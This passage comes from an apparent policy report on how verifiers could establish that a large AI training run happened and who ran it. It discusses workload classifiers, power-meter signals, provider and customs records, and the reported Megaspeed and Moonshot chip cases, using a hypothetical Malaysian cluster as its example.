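Even that error rate can make most flags wrong when a provider screens all its customers. Suppose 20 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs are training runs. At the published rates, the classifier would flag about 20 real runs and 30 other jobs. A flag on the Malaysian cluster would be more convincing, because its size and network already point to training.

Over five rounds, the researchers then disguised training as other work in 20 different ways and retrained their classifier to catch the disguises. On kinds of disguise it had not seen, its average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed by studying the classifier itself. But accuracy on the hardest workloads ranged from 43%, which is worse than a coin toss, to 87%.

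Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion, and this study from June fills part of that gap. But the study's largest jobs ran on one machine with eight chips, while the Malaysian cluster has 2,048 machines of that size. The method also assumes that the chip's measurements are genuine.

Sensors outside the chip make that assumption easier to satisfy. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current in accelerators' power cables 10 million times a second. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Gargiulo also tried four ways of disguising training as serving. For three of the four, a detector prepared with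 the other disguises caught at least 99% of the training. But a verifier would have to install such probes inside the machines, so the method can't help with a run that has already finished.

A meter on the cable feeding the building would be less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the rhythm of training steps in the power readings. Power is high while the chips calculate and drops about once a second, when they exchange results. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so they tracked it with a method borrowed from sonar. Given five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that replaced a declared serving workload, with false alarms in 1% of cases without a large run.

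Over 90 days, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 260 alarms at a site that only served users, so a verifier has to combine many readings before drawing a conclusion. Kimpson and colleagues combined a full day of readings and lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.1%. They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most successful escaped detection over a day in 13% of runs, but in small experiments it required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. That would extend a 45-day training run on the Malaysian cluster to between 87 and 165 days.

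These results come from simulated power data, and nobody appears to have repeated them at a real site with thousands of chips. In the simulation, the large run accounted for 90% of the AI power, so the method might work less well on a meter shared with other big tenants. It also detects any load with a similar rhythm, including work that is not training.

### What the provider cannot see

Many of these methods need data that the provider may not have. On a bare-metal lease, the customer would have to supply the chip measurements that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses. The provider would still have its own power and traffic readings, and many servers contain a small management computer that reports power and temperature independently of the customer's software.

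Confidential computing hides more, because the chip encrypts the customer's code, data and model so that even a provider that runs the machine's control software can't read them. The provider may also lose access to detailed chip measurements, since these can reveal information about the data. It would still know which machines the customer used and for how long, how much power they drew, and how much data they exchanged. Confidential computing does not yet work across enough chips to cover the Malaysian run.

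In both cases, the verifier has to rely on the customer's logs for job names, and then check that the logged jobs fit the power and traffic the provider measured.

The evidence also depends on whether the run has ended. Kimpson and colleagues' method needs at least two power readings a second. One-minute readings are adequate for finding busy hours, but they average out the rhythm. For a run that ended last spring, power records will probably show that the machines were busy, but not that they worked in step. Traffic records may be better evidence if the provider kept them. If the run is still going, the verifier should ask for a faster meter at once. Two readings a second for 90 days come to about 15.6 million numbers, which is a small file.

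### From the account to the developer

The developer is the company that decides what to train and controls the finished model, and its name may not be on the bill. For example, the invoice for the Malaysian cluster might name a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, and the reseller's invoice might name a four-month-old company in Singapore, owned by a holding company that a Californian developer owns. Such structures have ordinary tax and legal uses, so the chain isn't suspicious in itself, but the verifier needs a different document for each link. The reseller's contract identifies the Singapore company, the company register may list its shareholders, and the developer's annual report may list the holding company.

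The provider or the chip exporter may already have collected some of these documents when checking the customer, but those checks are only as reliable as the papers the customer showed. Fist notes that a customer that can pay for a leading training run can also afford shell companies and false identification. In 2024, Heim and colleagues noted that websites were already offering AI-generated photos of fake identity cards, and warned that forged business documents could follow.

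The source of the money is harder to disguise, because few providers would extend credit for a $71 million reservation to a company with no history. The contract file is therefore likely to record a large deposit or a guarantee from a richer company. The guarantor may well be the parent, or at least know who the parent is.

Another good way to identify the developer is to find out who used the cluster. Getting 16,384 accelerators to work together usually takes weeks of contact with the provider's engineers, who will have e-mail addresses and support requests from the customer's staff. If those staff all work for the Californian developer, that is better evidence of who trained the model than the list of directors in Singapore.

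A customer may also train a model for someone else. A specialist firm might build a language model for a bank, or a research group might train one with a sponsor's money and data. In these cases the customer runs the training, but another company may own the model. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that has a model developed for it and markets it under its own name can be the model's provider and have a provider's legal duties.

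To find such a client, the verifier should ask who supplied the training data and who received the finished model. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit format. The provider's traffic records should show a transfer of that size near the end of the reservation, and perhaps its destination. If the client uses the same cloud company, the file may never leave its network, and the verifier would instead look for a copy or a change of permissions between two accounts.

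The opposite mistake is to treat many users as one developer. A smaller cloud company might rent the whole Malaysian cluster and sublet it to 50 customers. The bill would look the same as if one developer had rented it, but the machines would fall into separate groups in the traffic records, and the company would have its own invoices to those customers.

A developer may have good reasons for not wanting its cloud provider to learn this. Fist asks whether a French AI lab would want an American provider, which is often a direct competitor, to track the models the lab is building. An independent auditor could examine the job logs and contracts and tell the provider only whether they matched its records.

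### Adding up use across accounts and providers

Once the verifier knows who the developer is, it has to find the developer's other computing. If the Malaysian customer had spread the cluster across eight accounts, each would have used about 4.4 million accelerator-hours, or 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilization. No account would have passed the EU threshold, even if all eight had taken part in the same run.

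The provider should therefore add up usage by the accounts' ultimate parent, not by account name, and include every region. Heim and colleagues regard this as relatively straightforward within one company, but it works only if the provider knows which accounts belong together. Accounts with different listed owners may be linked by a shared bank account, administrator or stored files, or by data passing between their machines. If a reseller is involved, the same hours may appear on both its bill and the provider's, and the verifier must count them only once.

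No provider can do the same across companies, because it doesn't know what its competitors' customers bought. Sharing that information may raise antitrust and privacy problems, and Egan and Heim recommended that the US government publish guidance on what cloud companies may tell each other. A regulator with legal power over each provider could collect the totals, as could an auditor with the developer's consent.

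Providers could also report to an intermediary instead of to each other. For each customer, they would send the monthly accelerator-hours and the code that identifies the customer's ultimate parent in an international register of companies. The intermediary would add up the hours for each code and contact the providers only when a total was unusually large. This would protect ordinary customers' privacy, but it would fail if one provider recorded the Californian parent and another only the Singapore company.

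Heim and colleagues think splitting a training run among providers to stay under a threshold would often be impractical. If a new generation of models needs ten times as much compute as the last, and the threshold is just above the last generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each. The argument is weaker for a fixed threshold that ordinary runs now exceed. The Malaysian run, at 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would need only five providers to stay below 10^25 at each. Splitting the run would not change the developer's own legal duty, which depends on the total for the model, but it would make the run harder to find.

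A large combined total of hours doesn't prove there was one training run. If a developer started training in Malaysia and continued with another provider in Thailand, it had to copy the partly trained model from one to the other. The verifier should look for a large transfer between the date the first cluster stopped and the date the second started. If both clusters worked on the model at the same time, they had to exchange data regularly, and each provider's traffic records should show this. Without either kind of traffic, the hours might belong to two different models.

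### Applying the tests to the Malaysian cluster

The table lists what would support the claim that one developer used the cluster for one training run, what would weaken it, and how to check for that weakness.

| Part of the claim | Supporting evidence | What would undermine it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips worked on one job | One fast network, with traffic across all 2,048 machines | Separate groups of machines with different start dates | Traffic records compared with job logs |
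| The job was training | Constant activity day and night, little internet traffic | Activity that follows users' demand, or mostly 64-bit arithmetic | Internet traffic and counters by number format |
| The measurements are genuine | Chip readings agree with power and traffic | Chip readings that only the customer could collect | Meters outside the customer's control |
| The customer did not disguise the work | Several kinds of measurement suggest the same use | High energy use that the declared work doesn't explain | A test run of the declared work on the same hardware |
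| The whole run took place here | No large model file arrived at the start | A partly trained model copied in or out | Transfer records, and records from other providers |
| The customer is the developer | Its own staff ran the jobs and it kept the model | A parent, client or sponsor supplied the money or data, or received the model | Guarantees, payments, contracts and administrators' names |
| There was only one user | One team submitted all the jobs | The customer rented machines out again | The customer's own sales invoices |

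Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare how they intend to use a large cluster and comparing the answer with automatic measurements. Even a false declaration is useful to a verifier, because the customer then has a specific account to defend. If the Singapore company said it was serving users in Southeast Asia, nearly constant activity at four in the morning and almost no internet traffic would be strong evidence against that claim.

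The company might then say it had been running climate simulations. Constant activity and heavy traffic between machines would fit that explanation, so the verifier would need the counters by number format, or the names of the scientists and their results. A genuine research group should be able to supply these easily. Few such groups could spend $71 million on a 90-day rental, and one that did could probably show a grant or government contract.

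If the company admitted the training but refused to say who it was for, the technical records would be of little further help, because power and traffic measurements are the same whoever owns the model. The verifier would have to trace who guaranteed the contract and where the finished model file was sent. These might lead to different companies, since the company that paid for the run may not be the one that now has the model. In that case, the verifier should name both and state what each one did.

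## Sites outside the cloud providers' records

Much of the evidence tying a training run to a developer comes from a cloud provider's contracts and measurements. If a Malaysian company had bought the 16,384 H100s itself and run them in its own building, or if the developer had owned the site, no American or European hyperscaler would have those records. The company running the machines would have its own logs, but it might refuse to share them, and an American court might have no power over it.

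To investigate a site that doesn't appear in cloud providers' records, a verifier has to start with the companies that supplied it and the customs offices and power companies that dealt with it.

### What suppliers may have kept

A site that runs without a hyperscaler still needs software, repairs and spare parts. Suppliers record these to get paid or to fix faults, so few have a reason to count hours of use.

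A local partner that runs licensed cloud software may pay the vendor a share of its sales, and will then send a statement showing how it calculated the payment. The statement is evidence that the partner sold something in that period, but the verifier also needs the price to estimate accelerator-hours. If the vendor's share is 10% and the partner paid $7.1 million for the quarter, sales were $71 million, or 35.5 million accelerator-hours at $2 each. At $2.50 each, the same payment would mean only 28.4 million hours, and some of the money may have come from storage or ordinary servers. A statement that lists quantities by product would remove most of this uncertainty. It would still leave out any computing the partner did for itself, because that computing was never sold.

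Software licenses are evidence of computing capacity. Nvidia, for example, sells its AI Enterprise package by the accelerator, usually for a year or more. A purchase of 16,384 licenses suggests that the buyer had, or expected to have, about that many chips. Those chips could work for at most 143.5 million hours in a year, about four times as many as in the 90-day example, so the licenses set only a loose upper limit on the hours used for training. A missing license is weak evidence that no training took place, because developers can train models with free software.

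Repair tickets are more specific. When an accelerator fails under warranty, the owner normally gives the manufacturer its serial number and error logs, and the manufacturer ships a replacement to a street address. These records can place a particular chip in a particular building on a known date, which is useful if the export papers end with a reseller in another country. The logs sometimes name the program that was running when the chip failed, but for AI work the name is usually just "python", the programming language most developers use.

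The number of tickets could give a very rough estimate of accelerator-hours. Meta's Llama 3 run had about one unexpected interruption for every 50,000 accelerator-hours, so 600 tickets might suggest 30 million. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because some interruptions aren't caused by faulty chips, failure rates differ between sites, and technicians who keep spare parts may not report every failure.

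Downloads of firmware, the low-level software stored on a chip or circuit board, are the weakest evidence. A manufacturer's records may show that an account downloaded a particular version on a particular day, which suggests that someone was maintaining that type of hardware. The records can't show how long the chips ran, or how many there were, since one download can update thousands of machines.

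### Nvidia's monitoring service

The chip maker Nvidia may have better evidence. In 2025 it launched a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. The operator installs a small program, or agent, on each machine, and the agent sends measurements to a website that Nvidia hosts. According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent describes the machine once, and again when something changes, and also sends regular readings. The readings include power, temperature, clock speed, utilization and memory, according to the agent's public description, which NVIDIA (2026) updated in April. The operator can view its whole fleet or one site at a time.

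If all 2,048 machines in the Malaysian building had run the agent, a verifier could add up their chips' busy hours to get accelerator-hours without the operator's bills. The power and clock readings would help estimate how hard the chips worked. However, "utilization" may again mean the share of time a chip was busy rather than the share of its peak speed. The readings also wouldn't show who was renting the machines, so the verifier would need another source for that.

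In December 2025 NVIDIA said that the service was optional and that its accelerators contained no hardware tracking technology, so a machine without the agent would leave nothing in the service's records. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the service. The aim is to let the Commerce Department audit which chips are where.

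Nvidia said the service already covers more than 100,000 data center processors, or about six clusters the size of the Malaysian one. That is a small share of the market. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers alone, although none had shipped by then.

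The new requirement may not give a verifier usage data. Its announced purpose is to confirm the identity and location of chips, and it is unclear whether auditors would see months of past activity or how long Nvidia keeps the data. A developer that buys accelerators only for its own use may not count as a neocloud. The agent runs on the machine's ordinary operating system, so whoever controls the machine can stop it. If the agents on 2,048 machines all stopped reporting for 90 days, a verifier would still have a reason to ask why.

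Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not said how it will enforce the rules or what penalties customers would face.

### Export filings and customs records

Export filings, which exporters submit electronically before a shipment leaves, can show how many chips left the United States and where they were supposed to go. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read these filings, but the public can't. A private auditor would have to get the exporter's copy.

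The filings show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today. Chips may since have broken, moved or changed owners, and they may have passed through several companies before reaching the site. Nvidia sells to some customers directly, but others buy from server makers or from resellers supplied by a few large distributors. Avellar and Grunewald think that tracing chips after a foreign company has bought them may be impractical without cooperation between governments, because an investigator would need that company's records. They suggest using the filings mainly to check that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

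Data centers that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep inventory logs and file reports twice a year. These reports would show whether the number of chips at a site had changed, but not how many hours the chips ran.

Customs records in the host country can confirm that the chips arrived. An import declaration normally gives the importer, the date and the value. It may describe the goods only as computers, but a large shipment would stand out by its value. At an assumed $250,000 per machine, the 2,048 servers would be worth about $512 million. If they arrived on 1 January, they could have supplied at most 35.4 million accelerator-hours by the end of March, so the verifier can use the arrival date to set an upper limit on computing use even without usage records.

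Imported chips may also leave the country. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some companies had rented space in local data centers, imported accelerators and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which cites the national news agency Bernama. Malaysia has had extra controls on the export and transit of American AI chips since July 2025, as The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports. A verifier should therefore ask for export permits as well as import declarations, though a missing permit doesn't prove that the chips are still in the country, because they may have been smuggled out.

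### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

On 12 November 2026 Johari said that Malaysian data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of accelerators they import. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) described this as a law under consideration, while Bernama reported a firmer plan. Parliament has not yet voted on it. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the Digital Ministry expects to introduce a data center bill in 2027 if the government approves it, so verifiers can't rely on these disclosures yet.

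The plan covers only accelerators subject to US export controls, which could make it harder to compare a site's declared chips with its declared electricity. If a building contained 10,000 Nvidia accelerators and 5,000 Chinese ones, the site would declare the electricity used by all 15,000 but list only the Nvidia chips. An inspector might suspect undeclared American chips when lawful Chinese ones were using the extra power.

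The government also knows little about users. Johari said that his ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China and was still collecting them. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements and had never had to disclose such information. He added that companies that only rent out space and power may not know who is using the machines. A landlord answering honestly might therefore name a cloud company but not its customers.

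If Malaysia passes the law, it would still give a verifier a starting point. Johari said that 55 of 117 approved data center projects were operating and that the government needed to know which companies were behind each one. A register with operators' names, chip numbers and electricity use would help a verifier choose which sites to investigate.

### What the electricity meter can show

Power companies measure energy to charge for it, and the site's operator can't easily change the readings. The first row of the table covers only the accelerators in the Malaysian cluster, at 700 watts each. The second covers the complete servers, at 10 kilowatts each. The third assumes that cooling and electrical losses add 30%.

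| What the power feeds | Power | Energy over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s | 11.5 megawatts | 24.8 gigawatt-hours |
| 2,048 complete servers | 20.5 megawatts | 44.2 gigawatt-hours |
| Servers, cooling and losses | 26.6 megawatts | 57.5 gigawatt-hours |

A verifier can also estimate computation from metered electricity use. Under the same assumptions, each H100 accounts for 1.625 kilowatts at the meter, so a reading of 57.5 gigawatt-hours corresponds to 35.4 million accelerator-hours at full load. At the 35% utilization used earlier, that is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

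The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the verifier knew nothing about the building and assumed that all the power went to the accelerators, the same reading would allow 82 million accelerator-hours. Newer machines could deliver more compute from fewer chips on the same power. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, the 20.5 megawatts that supplied the H100 servers could power about 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, with a combined 16-bit peak around 1.6 times that of the H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* raises similar doubts about using power data to catch smugglers, because chips' actual power draw varies and the plan lacks physical audits.

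Electricity records are more useful for ruling out a large run than for proving one. Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit format would take H100s at peak speed about 2.8 million accelerator-hours, or nearly 2 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. A building of H100s that used 1 gigawatt-hour over the whole period could not have trained a model past the threshold in that format. In 8-bit format, the minimum would be about half as much. The verifier should leave a margin because chips running below full power can do more arithmetic per unit of energy.

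The verifier needs the metered energy because the amount charged may include power that nobody used. Johari gave the example of a data center that reserves 100 megawatts, uses 50, and would have to pay for the rest. An operator could therefore have a large bill and mostly idle machines, just as a cloud customer can pay for a reservation without using it. If a site makes some of its own electricity, the power company's meter would miss that part, but fuel purchases or generator readings could fill the gap.

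An electricity meter can't show who used the machines or whether they were training a model. Power companies typically record large customers' use every 15 or 30 minutes, which is far too infrequent to capture the rise and fall in power use with each training step.

Meter readings also cannot reveal a tenant that only just exceeds the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access. The 750 H100s at that limit would draw about 1.2 megawatts including cooling, which is less than 5% of the power for the example's cluster and about 1% of the power on a 100-megawatt campus.

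People who worked at the site can supply the missing name. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programs and staff interviews as separate ways to verify what a data center did, and consider both relatively simple and well precedented. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Megaspeed

Several reports from 2025 and 2026 describe Chinese companies gaining access to restricted Nvidia chips. The best-documented case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing power from Southeast Asian data centers, including some in Malaysia, and that it is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

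If Megaspeed rented out machines that stayed in Malaysia, it should have customer accounts, job logs and invoices. If the machines were diverted out of the country, investigators would look for empty racks, false inventories and shipping papers. Proof that Megaspeed had Chinese customers would not show that it had smuggled anything.

Investigators have used suppliers' records in the Megaspeed case. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month. BIS agents and Singaporean officials also inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, but the departments did not disclose in the statement what the inspection found. The Justice Department now leads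 a criminal investigation, though it announced no charges against Megaspeed in the statement.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or could become involved in diversion. This reason does not establish that diversion happened. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

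The listing could also reduce the evidence that suppliers collect. It requires a license to send Megaspeed anything covered by American export rules, and BIS will presume that it should refuse applications. American companies would probably have to stop sending Megaspeed most spare parts and updates, so they would have no new support tickets or download records to show an investigator.

Reuters reported on 12 November that Malaysia's government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. By 24 November, Johari was saying agencies were checking the company, and he referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister. A verifier might get Speedmatrix's records more easily through such an investigation than from Washington.

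### Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers

Moonshot AI is the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, alleged that it had used servers with GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The word "likely" matters because access to servers doesn't show that a company trained anything on them. AFP's *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* doesn't name a Thai operator or give a number of chips or hours. Hamit (2026) wrote the next day in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Moonshot had not publicly responded.

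Bloomberg later reported on documents showing that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Even if they are genuine, the servers would have only 256 chips in total, assuming the usual eight per server. Those chips would need more than a year at 35% utilization to reach 10^25 FLOP, so this rental alone could not explain a very large training run.

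Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* cites a CNBC report that Moonshot was in talks to lease clusters of at least 8,000 accelerators in Europe, mainly to run models for users, and was also interested in training capacity. Talks leave e-mails and perhaps a draft contract, but no usage records.

Other reports name the developer but do not give the exact location of the site. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the Commerce Secretary in November 2026, citing press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. Because her letter cites press reports, it is not independent evidence of that training.

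Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* relays a New York Times report about a Malaysian data center called A201. The data center is expected to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers and to supply a Chinese technology company. It has no past training runs to investigate, but a verifier could ask the operator now to keep records from the first day.

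The table shows who ran each site, as far as the reports make clear, and whether an American or European hyperscaler would have the usage data.

| Reported case | Operator | Would a hyperscaler's records show the use? |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's Southeast Asian sites | Probably Megaspeed or its affiliates | Probably not, unless Megaspeed rented the machines from one |
| Moonshot in Thailand | Not named | Only if a hyperscaler ran the servers or resold them |
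| Moonshot's 32 servers in China | Unclear | Probably not |
| Moonshot's talks in Europe | At least one European data center | No use to record unless a deal followed |
| Alibaba and ByteDance abroad | Unclear | Only if they rented from a hyperscaler |
| A201 in Malaysia | A company other than the Chinese user | Probably not |

Alibaba is a large cloud company with data centers in several countries, including Malaysia. If it trained a model at one of its own sites, it would have the allocation and job logs, and American providers' records would not show the training.

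Asking the hyperscalers is still worthwhile when the operator is unknown. For example, AWS opened a region in Thailand in January 2025, so investigators with a court order could ask whether Moonshot or any account linked to it had rented machines there. A negative answer would remove AWS from the list of possible operators, though AWS might miss an account hidden behind a reseller.

### What contracts could add

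Nvidia already uses its sales terms to influence who rents its chips, but reports of the terms differ. NDTV Profit reported that Nvidia will not sell to buyers that rent more than 50% of their accelerators to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reported a limit of 49% of capacity, while the Financial Times, according to The Vanguard USA, reported a limit of 49% of new business. An operator with many old customers could meet one limit and break another, so a useful contract would have to define what the percentage measures.

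A percentage must also be supported by hours or chip numbers. The operator of a large site could stay within Nvidia's cap and still exceed the limit in the November rule, so it would need dated records of each customer's allocation to show that it had complied with both.

Cloud companies that license their software to local partners could require a monthly report for each site, listing the accelerator-hours used, the type of chip, the largest number of chips each customer held at once, and each customer's ultimate parent company. The report would have to include free use and the partner's own projects, which a revenue-share statement can miss. The licensed software probably meters use already, so it could produce the usage figures automatically, leaving the partner fewer chances to edit them.

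The contract should also let the vendor pass the report to an auditor or regulator. Otherwise, a vendor might have the hours a verifier needs but be unable to disclose them. The partner's customers would have to agree too, because the partner's confidentiality promises to them could otherwise block the report. Tan suggested that Malaysia create a confidential reporting channel so that authorities could identify affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. Software vendors could report through the same channel.

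Keeping records longer would close another gap. A partner could agree to keep scheduling logs for five years, send the vendor a daily hash of them, and let the vendor inspect the originals.

Chip makers could add terms of their own. Nvidia could require buyers to leave its agent running and to let it keep a year or more of activity data. It could also use the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose, in which the supplier asks for particular chips back at short notice. A buyer that had secretly sent those chips elsewhere would struggle to comply. Returning the chips would show that the buyer still had them, but not how it had used them.

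If the site's operator rents the building, the lease could require a separate electricity meter for each tenant. This would cost little in a new building and would give a verifier readings that the tenant doesn't control.

These terms bind only the companies that sign them. A developer that buys second-hand accelerators may never deal with Nvidia, and a vendor may be reluctant to punish a partner that brings in a lot of revenue. BIS could make usage reports a condition of an export license, which would add the threat of government penalties. It already requires inventory logs from validated end users. Local law may still obstruct such reporting. Chinese law, for instance, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval.

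A supplier's best chance to add terms for machines already in place is when the operator renews a license or support contract. An operator that uses free software and does its own repairs may never need to renew either.
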